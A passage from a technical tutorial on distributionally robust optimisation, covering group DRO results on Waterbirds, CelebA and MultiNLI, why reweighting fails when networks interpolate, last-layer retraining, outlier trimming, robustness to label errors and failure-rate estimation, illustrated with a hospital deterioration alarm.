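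A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance, for example by drawing equally often from every group. For convex losses, there is always a set of fixed weights for which group DRO's solution is one of the models that minimize the weighted loss, but developers would have to solve the DRO problem to find those weights. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO selects the third because its worst-group loss is the lowest. With any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so the third, at 0.6, is never selected. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind.

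Developers may also have unlabelled records from the place where they will use the model. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the inputs from those records and mixes only the groups' relationships between inputs and outcomes. In a simulation with two sources, this method had a lower worst-case risk than group DRO or ERM, but the risk was measured over the same set of distributions the method was designed for.

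### Software for DRO

*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library with 14 DRO formulations and nine kinds of model, which combine into 79 methods. The uncertainty sets include Wasserstein balls, chi-squared and KL balls, total variation and CVaR. The library solves convex programs for linear and kernel models and uses approximations for tree ensembles and neural networks. It can also compute the worst-case distribution for a trained linear model, so developers can check whether that distribution is plausible.

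The *dro* library (Wang, Liu and colleagues) is much faster than earlier implementations. With 10,000 records, KL training took 2.3 seconds instead of 32, and a form of CVaR that protects against shifts in the inputs took 2.7 seconds instead of more than two hours. The paper lists group DRO only as a future addition, but version 0.4.3 of the library includes it for linear models and neural networks. Another library, *skwdro* (Florian, Azizian and colleagues, 2026), adds Wasserstein DRO to models written in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning package.

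### Group DRO on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer.

- **Waterbirds:** The model decides whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
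- **CelebA:** The model decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- **MultiNLI:** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, has a second sentence that contains such a word but does follow from the first.

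Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, an image network, for the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, for the third. Both had already been trained on other data. When the researchers trained the networks with the usual settings until they fitted almost every record, both ERM and group DRO had poor worst-group accuracy. To prevent such a close fit, the researchers then either made the penalty on large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual or stopped training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

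| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
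| | Equal group weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Compared with ERM at its best settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. With early stopping, the worst-group gap on Waterbirds was 79 points, but early stopping had made ERM far worse, so it isn't a realistic way to use ERM.

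Equal group weights achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. There, the network seems to have improved on the rare group while getting worse on others. Group DRO can correct this during training because a group's weight rises with its loss.

Under standard regularisation, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. When a network fits the training data almost perfectly, every group's training loss is near zero, so group DRO has no worst group left to improve, and the errors appear only on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this situation, which is true for CelebA and MultiNLI, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

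### Why reweighting can leave the model unchanged

Fitting every training example with almost no loss is called interpolation. Many different models can interpolate the same records, and they may make different predictions for new patients. Zhai and colleagues proved that in a linear model with more parameters than records, putting extra weight on group B does not lead training to an interpolating model that suits B.

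Let the model predict b·x, and let the loss be half the squared error. If record i has weight qᵢ, one step of gradient descent with step size η is

b ← b − η Σᵢ qᵢ (b·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The argument takes four steps:

1. Each update adds a multiple of every record's input xᵢ to b. The weights affect the multiples but not the inputs.
2. After any number of updates, b therefore equals its starting value plus c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ for some numbers c₁ to cₙ.
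3. Zero loss requires b·xᵢ = yᵢ for every record, which gives n equations for these n numbers.
4. If no record's input is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution.

All reweighting schemes that reach zero loss from the same starting point therefore end at that solution, even if the weights change during training. ERM, which gives every record the same weight, ends there too.

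Suppose a model with three coefficients starts at (0, 0, 0) and learns from two patients. One has inputs (1, 0, 1) and outcome 1, and the other has inputs (0, 1, 1) and outcome 0. Training ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), whether the second patient counts once or a hundred times. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) also fit both patients perfectly, but for a new patient with inputs (0, 0, 1) they predict 0, while the trained model predicts 1/3. Changing how much each patient counts cannot make training end at (1, 0, 0) instead.

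Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result by training a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same coefficients.

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it, so the coefficients keep growing during training. Their direction determines the predictions. For linear models whose record weights settle at positive values, Zhai and colleagues proved that this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest records. The weights can change how quickly this happens, but they don't change the final direction.

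### From linear models to wide networks

A very wide neural network changes so little in training that a linear model can approximate it closely. The inputs of this linear model are the network's gradients at the start of training, which measure how much each parameter affects the prediction. Zhai and colleagues used this approximation to show that reweighting and ERM also give nearly the same predictions in wide networks. The bound on the difference is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so it halves when the network becomes 16 times as wide.

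The proof for wide networks assumes that

- every layer is fully connected and wide enough, and the final layer's connection weights start at zero
- the activation function, which transforms each unit's output, is smooth
- the loss is the squared error
- the record weights settle at positive values
- the records' starting gradients are linearly independent
- training uses small steps and continues indefinitely.

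ResNet-50 does not meet these conditions because it has convolutional layers and an activation function with a sharp corner. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for networks that stay almost linear may not carry over to others. The theorem may therefore explain what Sagawa and colleagues saw, but it does not prove that every large network will behave the same way.

A weak penalty on the parameters does not solve the problem. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a penalised wide network still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of √ε. To make a real difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data so closely.

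### How the theorem fits the experiments

The strong penalties and early stopping kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, so the training objective determined which errors remained. With early stopping on Waterbirds, group DRO classified 80.1% of the training images correctly on average and 74.2% in its worst group. ERM had a higher average, 86.2%, but classified only 7.1% correctly in its worst group.

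With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO still had a training accuracy of 99.1%. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns loss, because accuracy can be high even when the loss is well above zero. For example, a classifier that gives every correct answer a probability of 60% has perfect accuracy and a logarithmic loss of 0.51.

Limited training time also helps explain Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds under standard regularisation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that even a network's last layer approaches the maximum-margin classifier extremely slowly. Weights that in theory affect only how fast training converges can therefore affect the model developers get in practice.

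Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping than Sagawa and colleagues. They cite two large benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly improve on ERM in realistic tasks, even with early stopping. Zhai still concludes in a later thesis, *Contextures* (2025), that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the distribution shifts.

### Stopping the network from fitting everything

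Developers should first compare each group's training loss with its loss on held-out records. If the training loss is near zero in every group but the held-out loss is high in one, changing the group weights is unlikely to help much. If that group's training loss is also high, changing the weights can still help.

Strong penalties and early stopping are the simplest remedies, but the right strength depends on the model. A stronger penalty helped ResNet-50 but not BERT, for which only early stopping worked. Developers must also choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, since ordinary validation would lead them to fit the training data more closely.

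Group DRO still performs well on the image datasets in recent comparisons. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, both within a point of the original results. On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy is only 69.0%, compared with an average of 89.9%. The gap is smaller on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports 74.5% for the worst group and 78.9% on average.

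Even a regularised network fits small groups more closely than large ones. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√nₖ to each group's training loss, where nₖ is the number of records in the group and developers tune C. With C = 2, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,000 gets 0.04, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

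Developers can also change the loss so that groups influence the final model even when it fits every record. One approach requires a larger margin for records from small groups, which pushes the decision boundary further from them. Zhai and colleagues point out that some of these corrections change only the path of training. For linear models, adding a constant to the scores does not change the final classifier, but multiplying them by a group-specific factor does. Another approach uses a loss that falls more slowly as the model becomes more confident, so that the weights still affect the final direction. More data or better pretraining can also help, because the final model in the theorem depends on the training records and the starting point.

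### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear model whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Developers can train the whole network with ERM, then freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on held-out records. The last layer often has fewer parameters than there are held-out records, so it cannot fit them all, and the weights given to each record affect the result again.

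They may need to be larger than developers expect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied two classes of unequal size. If the smaller class makes up a share π of the records, the usual method multiplies its loss by (1 − π)/π, so that both classes count equally. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of records. When δ is below 2π, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

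(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)

Suppose 10% of patients deteriorate and the last layer has 500 features. The usual weight is 9, however many records the hospital has.

| Held-out records | δ | Weight that equalises the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 11.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 3,000 | 0.17 | 49 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | none |

With 2,500 records or fewer, no weight is large enough to bring the smaller class's error rate down to the larger class's. The formula assumes normally distributed features, squared loss and large numbers of features and records. In tests on real images, the best weight also rose as the number of records fell. Discarding records from the larger class can also balance the classes, but it worsens the shortage of data. The hospital would keep only 1,000 of its 5,000 records, and δ would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

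For groups, the best-known version is deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on a held-out set with equal numbers from every group, so developers need group labels for only that set. Other researchers had found that retraining could help even without balanced groups. In experiments by Hill and colleagues, however, retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same balance of groups as the training set, but it raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the balance was better. These results did not support their initial suspicion that fresh records gave the last layer a better geometry to work with. A hospital that sets aside a random tenth of its records and retrains the last layer on them therefore shouldn't expect much benefit for group B.

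Retraining the last layer also fails if the earlier layers have not learned the features it needs. In *UNMASK* (2026), deep feature reweighting reduced BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%. A version that also fine-tuned the network reached 68.6%. The best result, 73.9%, came from SCER, which regularises the network's internal representations and appears to be the method from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). With RoBERTa, a related language model, deep feature reweighting reached 70.9% and ERM reached 71.3%. The worst group contained only 87 test examples, so each one counted for more than a percentage point. The differences between the better methods may therefore be due to chance, but the 24-point fall is less likely to be.

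Results vary widely between networks and datasets. In last-layer experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found worst-group accuracies of 20% to 84% for ERM and averages of 63% to 95% for robust methods. These figures exclude the 33 of 200 training runs whose worst-group accuracy was below a set minimum. A hospital choosing a method would want to know how often training fails like this.

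Developers can also freeze most of a network and train a small number of added parameters. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) does this with a vision transformer, a newer image network design than ResNet-50. The method, D2CP, trains about 94,000 parameters, or 0.11% of the network, and needs no group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. These figures are close to or above group DRO's, but the different network makes the comparison uncertain. D2CP also still trains about 20 times as many parameters as there are training images in Waterbirds, so a small share of a large network can be enough to interpolate a small dataset.

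### Training without group labels

A hospital may not have recorded the groups that matter, or may not know what they are. Giving each outcome equal weight can still help if a neglected group is concentrated in a rare outcome. In CelebA, blond hair is the rarer class, so equal weighting also gives blond men more weight. MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so equal weighting has no effect on that dataset.

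Another approach treats records that an ERM model predicts badly as a sign of a neglected group. Hill and colleagues describe automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer with each held-out record weighted in proportion to

exp(−γp) / (number of held-out records with the same outcome)

Here p is the probability that the ERM model gave the correct outcome, and developers tune γ. With γ = 4, a patient whose outcome had a predicted probability of 10% gets about 25 times the weight of one with the same outcome and a predicted probability of 90%. Hill and colleagues found that this method works mainly because it balances the groups indirectly. The method would not help if the badly predicted patients were spread evenly across the groups, or if their recorded outcomes were wrong.

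Just Train Twice applies a similar idea to the whole network by training it again with more weight on the records it got wrong the first time. In *UNMASK*, it barely changed BERT's worst-group accuracy, which was 62.5% compared with 62.1% for ERM.

Many methods that need no group labels for training still use them on validation data to choose settings such as γ or the stopping time. The hospital might therefore label a few hundred validation records by hand, with enough patients from each group it is worried about. Without any group labels, it can still train for CVaR over the worst tenth of cases, but it cannot measure whether the model has improved for group B.

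## Training when the data themselves may be wrong

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives more weight to records that a model predicts badly. Some of those records are correct and describe patients for whom the model needs to improve. Others are wrong because someone entered the wrong outcome or a sensor failed, and giving them extra weight makes the model worse. Developers who suspect errors have to specify which errors they consider possible and use a training method that limits how much those errors harm the model.

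### Faults as sets of possible datasets

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, represent unreliable records by a set of datasets. The set contains every dataset that developers might have had if nobody had made mistakes. For the hospital's 10,000 records, it could take these forms:

| Fault | What the hospital knows | Possible datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcomes | At most 2% are wrong | The recorded data with up to 200 outcomes changed |
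| Inaccurate readings | Thermometers are accurate to 0.2 degrees | The recorded data with any temperature moved by up to 0.2 degrees |
| Missing readings | 300 patients have no pulse reading | The recorded data with any plausible pulse filled in for each |
| Foreign or planted records | Up to 50 records don't belong | The recorded data with up to 50 records removed |
| Missing patients | Up to 20 patients from a minority are absent | The recorded data with up to 20 such patients added |

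Knowing how the errors arose can make the uncertainty set much smaller. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model that predicts which IBM employees will resign within six months. Its training data labelled people who had resigned as leaving and everyone still employed as staying. Some of the "staying" employees were about to resign, so their labels were wrong, but the "leaving" labels were correct. If about 4% of staff resign every six months, a company with 10,000 employees should therefore allow for about 400 changes from "staying" to "leaving" and none the other way. It could avoid most of the errors by taking a staff list from six months ago and checking who has resigned since, though the model would then learn from older data.

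Sometimes the set depends on a moral judgement. Meyer and colleagues consider salary records affected by discrimination. Developers could assume that women's salaries should have been up to $10,000 higher, or that men's should have been up to $10,000 lower. These assumptions produce different sets, and a prediction may be reliable under one but not the other.

### Why DRO magnifies errors

An employee who is about to resign probably resembles people who have already resigned, so a good model predicts that this employee will leave. Because the record is wrongly labeled "stayed", that prediction has a high loss. DRO then gives the record more weight, which trains the model to predict that such people stay.

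The ten losses from the earlier example show how large the effect can be. Their CVaR over the worst fifth is 0.65, and the record with a loss of 0.8 has half the weight. Suppose that record is an error. Without it, nine records remain, and the worst fifth of nine is 1.8 records, so the CVaR is

(0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) / 1.8 = 0.41

Removing the error lowers the CVaR by 0.24 but the ordinary average by only 0.07, from 0.20 to 0.13.

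If a share ε of the records is wrong and those records have the highest losses, they receive a share ε/β of the weight in a CVaR over the worst fraction β. With 2% errors, they receive 10% of the weight when β is 20%, 20% when β is 10%, and all of it when β is 2%. The same errors can therefore do more damage when developers want to protect a smaller group.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. CVaR and chi-squared training were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training even though their losses fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, discarded the 200 records with the highest losses and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, DRO became accurate and stable. When they reversed 20% of the labels in this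 cleaned dataset, ERM performed slightly worse and DRO much worse. The label reversal is better evidence that data errors harm DRO, because the 1,000 discarded records may have included difficult cases that were correct.

### Trimming before taking the worst case

DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, discards the records with the highest losses before it looks for the worst case. Zhai and colleagues assume that

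training distribution = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × any other distribution

Let P′ be a distribution that could remain after removing a share ε of the training distribution. The objective is then

minimise over h the minimum over P′ of the maximum over Q near P′ of the expected loss under Q

In training, each batch goes through three steps:

1. Compute the loss on every record in the batch.
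2. Discard the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute the worst-case loss on the rest, and adjust the model to reduce it.

A discarded record stays in the dataset and can count again if the model later predicts it better. With ε = 10%, this procedure gives the ten losses a CVaR of 0.41, as above.

The theory holds for any ε below one half, provided it is at least the true share of wrong records. The remaining error depends on how common very high losses are in the clean data. If the losses have a finite 2k-th moment, the clean CVaR of the model that minimises the objective exceeds the lowest attainable by at most the order of ε^(1 − 1/(2k)). For the chi-squared version, the order is ε^(1/2 − 1/(2k)), and k must exceed 1. With 1% contamination and k = 2, these powers are 0.03 and 0.32, so contamination could harm the chi-squared version much more. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method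 can achieve a better order in general.

The constants can be large. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives the limit on the excess for CVaR as 4σε^(1 − 1/(2k))/β, where σ measures the typical size of the losses. For k = 1, σ is the root-mean-square loss, which is 0.32 for the ten losses. With 1% contamination (ε = 0.01) and β = 0.2, the limit is 0.64, about as large as the original CVaR.

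Experiments give a better idea of the practical benefit. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in all six comparisons, although the confidence intervals overlap in three of them (both on CivilComments, and chi-squared on CelebA). Average accuracy was still lower than with ERM. On CelebA, it was 82.2% with the trimmed chi-squared method and 95.0% with ERM. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the final models, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without such labels.

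The right amount to trim is hard to judge. On CelebA, with β = 0.2, worst-group accuracy peaked when training discarded 0.5% of the records and fell when it discarded more. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the records are wrong. But accuracy may have fallen because training was discarding valid records from small groups. The smallest group contains only about 0.8% of the records, so trimming 1% could remove all of it.

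Less extreme objectives can need trimming too. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) presents a smoother form of DRO that does not optimise directly for the worst case. The paper adds a trimming step because aversion to uncertainty still tends to give too much weight to outliers, which are records that lie far from the rest or fit badly.

### Wasserstein sets that allow for outliers

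A Wasserstein ball has a different weakness, because large errors in a few records can greatly increase the distance. Suppose errors have moved 1% of the hospital's records by 100 units each. The distance between the recorded data and the clean data is then 1, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the recorded data does not contain the clean data. A ball of radius 1 would contain them, but it would also contain data in which every patient's record has moved by one unit.

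Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance instead. Their version first replaces whichever share ε of the probability makes the distance smallest, then measures how far the rest has to move. With ε = 1%, the distance in this example is zero. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a radius ρ under this distance whose spread stays below a limit. Without the limit, the worst distribution could put the replaced share of the probability anywhere.

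If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the chosen model's regret on them is at most of the order of

K × (ρ + √(dε))

where d is the number of values in each record and K is the steepest slope of the best model's loss. The guarantee holds for contamination of up to 49%, and no method can achieve a better order in general. If the best model's loss depends on only k combinations of the values, k replaces d. With 1% contamination and 100 values per record, the second term is K × 1 in general but K × 0.1 when k = 1, leaving out constants.

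Nietert and colleagues show that for some losses, including the absolute error of a linear model, developers can solve the problem as a convex program. They first need a rough estimate of the centre of the clean data. A trimmed mean of each reading is good enough if no more than a third of the records are wrong.

In one test, Nietert and colleagues corrupted 10% of the records by multiplying their inputs by 8 and their outcomes by −64, and also shifted every outcome by 0.1. With 10 to 100 records, the method had low regret when they set its expected contamination to 10% or 20%. They had designed the errors so that ordinary Wasserstein DRO could do arbitrarily badly, and subtler errors might leave a smaller gap between the two methods. Developers who don't know every setting still need good estimates of the size of the small movements, and of either the contamination or the spread, to match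 the guarantee.

### Separating past errors from future shifts

Li and colleagues criticise both approaches. They argue that DORO's algorithm may not find the minimum its guarantee applies to, because high-loss records are not always the wrong ones. In their example, the task is to estimate the mean of normally distributed records under squared loss. Suppose each record contains 100 values with mean 0 and variance 1, and errors have replaced 10% of the records with the same point, 10 units from the centre.

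Distance from the centre does not distinguish these wrong records, because a correct record with 100 values is also about 10 units away. The wrong records shift the initial estimate 1 unit towards them. The squared distance from that estimate is 81 for a wrong record and about 101 for a typical correct one. DORO therefore discards the most distant 10% of records, all of them correct, and its next estimate is closer to the wrong records.

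The objection to outlier-robust Wasserstein sets is that they can drop the records with the lowest losses and keep those with the highest. With a radius of zero and no limit on spread, the computable version minimises the average loss over the worst 1 − ε of the records. For the ten losses and ε = 10%, it drops a record with zero loss and keeps the one with a loss of 0.8, which gives an average of 0.22. Trimming the 0.8 would give 0.13. Li and colleagues conclude that these sets suit outliers among future cases better than errors in the training data.

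This criticism leaves out the limit on spread in Nietert and colleagues' definition. That limit restricts how much weight distant records can have. The criticism is stronger when developers know little about the spread, or when the errors lie among the correct records. For example, a reversed outcome for a patient with ordinary readings does not increase the spread of the readings.

The method that Li and colleagues propose handles past errors and future shifts separately. For linear models whose losses have a limited slope, a 1-Wasserstein ball amounts to a norm penalty on the coefficients, as described earlier. The penalty does not depend on the data, so only the average loss needs protection from errors. Each training step requires a weighted average of the records' inputs, and the algorithm estimates it as follows:

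1. Find the direction in which the weighted inputs vary most.
2. Reduce the influence of the records that lie furthest from the average in that direction.
3. Recalculate the average and repeat, until the total influence removed exceeds a set share.

In the example with 100 values, the variance is 9.9 in the direction of the wrong records and about 1 in every other direction. Along that direction, the wrong records are 9 units from the average, while nearly all the correct ones are within 4, so the first pass removes all the wrong records.

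The guarantee covers an adversary who inspects the clean records and then replaces any share ε of them below one half. The worst-case loss exceeds the best attainable loss by at most a constant times the product of √ε, the slope of the loss, the spread of the inputs and the size of the best model's coefficients. Quadrupling the share of replaced records therefore doubles the bound on this gap.

This limit does not depend on the number of inputs, but for linear models the result of Nietert and colleagues with k = 1 also grows as √ε. A clearer advantage is that the number of records needed grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The general finite-sample guarantee for the outlier-robust sets, by contrast, includes the Wasserstein distance between the clean records and their population, which shrinks very slowly as records are added when there are many inputs.

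Li and colleagues' method works for logistic regression, support vector machines and regression with absolute error. It does not cover squared loss or neural networks, and it protects only against shifts in the inputs. A hospital with a deep network would have to rely on trimming, or use Li and colleagues' method only on the network's last layer and accept that errors may already have affected the earlier layers.

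### Whether a repair would change the prediction

Developers can also leave the training method as it is and check each prediction. If every dataset in the set of possible datasets would lead to the same prediction for a patient, the errors do not matter for that patient. There are far too many datasets to train on each, but for least-squares regression Meyer and colleagues found an exact shortcut for wrong outcomes. The prediction for a new patient is a weighted sum of the training outcomes:

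prediction = z₁y₁ + … + zₙyₙ

The weights z depend on the inputs but not on the outcomes, so changing outcome yᵢ by δ changes the prediction by zᵢδ. To find the lowest prediction that k wrong outcomes could produce, developers calculate how much changing each outcome could lower the prediction, then subtract the k largest reductions from the original prediction.

Suppose the model codes deterioration as 1 and stability as −1, and predicts deterioration when the weighted sum of the recorded outcomes is positive. A patient's sum is 0.30, and the most influential records with an outcome of 1 have weights of 0.06, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Reversing an outcome changes its value by 2, so reversing the first three lowers the sum by 0.28, to 0.02. Reversing the fourth lowers it to −0.02. The prediction therefore stays the same if any three outcomes are wrong, but can change if four are.

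Meyer and colleagues applied the check to mortgage approvals, to whether people in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, and to images of handwritten ones and sevens. The table gives the share of test predictions that no allowed set of wrong labels could change.

| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgages | Income | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 88.1% | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
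| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

With 1% of labels in doubt, almost half of the income predictions could change. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how many would change. The check assumes that the errors fall on the records that most affect a given person's prediction, and those records differ from person to person. Errors scattered at random would partly cancel out.

Knowing more about the errors narrows the range. When any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, no prediction was stable, but when only positive labels of white people could be wrong, over 60% were. Predictions for the group whose labels were in doubt usually gained less stability than predictions for everyone else. Even without restrictions on which labels could be wrong, predictions for men were consistently more stable than predictions for women in four of the five states, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

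A stronger penalty on the coefficients makes more predictions stable but lowers accuracy. For predictions that remain unstable, Meyer and colleagues suggest that the model abstain or that a human review the case. They also mention giving the affected person the most favourable outcome in the range, which is rarely possible when loans or hospital beds are limited.

### A guarantee from counting votes

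Neural networks have no such formula, but a vote among many models can give a guarantee for any kind of model. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Use each record's number to assign it to one of 51 groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with fixed settings and a fixed random seed.
3. For a new patient, take the prediction that most models make.

A wrong or planted record can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 38 models predict deterioration and 13 do not. Twelve bad records could at most reduce the majority to 26 against 25, so the prediction stands whatever those records contain, but thirteen could reverse it. As with the previous check, this guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same, and it may still be wrong.

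However, each model learns from fewer records, about 196 here. To withstand errors in 1% of the records, or 100 of them, the hospital would need at least 201 models, and all 201 would have to agree. Each would learn from about 50 records, only five of them from group B. The models would probably disagree most about group B, the patients who most need protection, so the guarantee would be weakest for them.

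### Wrong records or rare patients

Suppose 100 of the hospital's records share an unusual combination of readings. All 100 patients are recorded as having deteriorated, although the rest of the data suggests they should have been stable. They may be a rare type of patient, or a software fault may have reversed their outcomes. The dataset is identical in both cases, so no training algorithm can distinguish them. A model that learns from these records will raise false alarms if the recorded outcomes are wrong, and a model that ignores them will miss real emergencies if the outcomes are right.

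DRO in effect treats such records as real, while trimming treats them as errors. In the earlier example, three of the ten records belonged to group B, with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Trimming the record with the 0.8 loss lowers the group's average loss from 0.4 to 0.2. If that record is correct, the trimmed average understates the group's loss by half.

The hospital has to look beyond the dataset, for example at the original charts. The records that DRO weights most heavily are a good place to start because they affect the model most. If staff checked a random 20 of the 100 charts and found all 20 outcomes wrong, they could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of the 100 were correct.

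Some unusual records have no similar ones in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. They inspected such cases manually. A model's predictions for these cases may appear confident, but confidence is usually measured by distance from the decision boundary, which means little where there are hardly any records.

Inspection can also reveal correct records that will mislead a model. In the resignation project, some features predicted well only because IBM had acquired a company whose employees' contracts required them to stay for a fixed period. The pattern would disappear when that period ended. The researchers noticed it because they had insisted on a model whose rules people could read.

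Trimming, reweighting and inspecting records cannot help where there are no records. In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) propose looking for such gaps before training by comparing the data with an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field and how they vary. They built ontologies for emergency vehicles, which self-driving cars must recognise, and for image quality, so that developers can find variations missing from the training images.

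A hospital could do the same with ages, illnesses and monitoring devices, though it would find gaps only in the characteristics it describes. Even ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 records would average fewer than ten per combination. Many combinations would be empty, and clinicians would have to decide which could occur and which need more data before the alarm goes into use.

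## Estimating failures over the cases a model will actually meet

A model's operational risk is its average loss on the patients a hospital actually treats. This depends partly on chance, so even the model with the lowest possible expected loss can do badly on those patients. Chance matters less when there are many patients, but failures too rare to appear in testing can still happen hundreds of times.

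### A hundred patients

If the alarm fails on 1% of patients, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure among 100 patients is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Patients | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that 3% or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.0001% |

If 1,000 clinics each used the alarm on 100 patients, about 79 would see a failure rate of 3% or more. Those clinics might suspect a fault, even though their alarm is the same as everyone else's. A small trial can also mislead a hospital choosing between models. On 100 patients, a model with a 2% failure rate has about an 18% chance of failing less often than one with a 1% rate.

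These figures assume that the hospital knows which distribution its patients come from. Suppose the 1% average failure rate combines a rate of 0.5% in group A with 5.5% in group B, which makes up a tenth of patients. In a ward of 100 patients from group B, the chance of three or more failures is 92%, compared with 8% at the average rate.

Failures can also cluster. If one ward in 100 has a faulty sensor that makes the alarm fail for every patient there, the average failure rate is still 1%, but all 100 failures are in that ward.

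### No failures in testing

Developers often test a model, see no failures and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the answer for side effects in small medical trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

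p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

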